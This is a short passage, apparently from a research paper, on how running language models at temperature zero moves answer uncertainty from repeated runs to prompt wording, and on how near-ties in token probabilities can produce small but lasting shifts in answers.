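| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At temperature zero, a model can give the same answer every time a researcher repeats one wording, then reverse its answer completely when the wording changes. The uncertainty has shifted from repeated runs to the choice of wording. Debevc and colleagues found this pattern in the larger models, most clearly in Qwen. As they lowered the temperature, total noise stayed roughly the same, but small changes to the prompt had larger effects. The signal was strongest at low temperatures, so these settings can still be useful if the researcher also varies the wording.

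Osman and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so some of the differences in answers across their prompts may come from near-ties of this kind. Near-ties may also explain why the changes in the MIT data were small but lasting. If an update raises the probability of a phrase from 49% to 51%, a model at temperature zero will switch to that phrase and keep using it.
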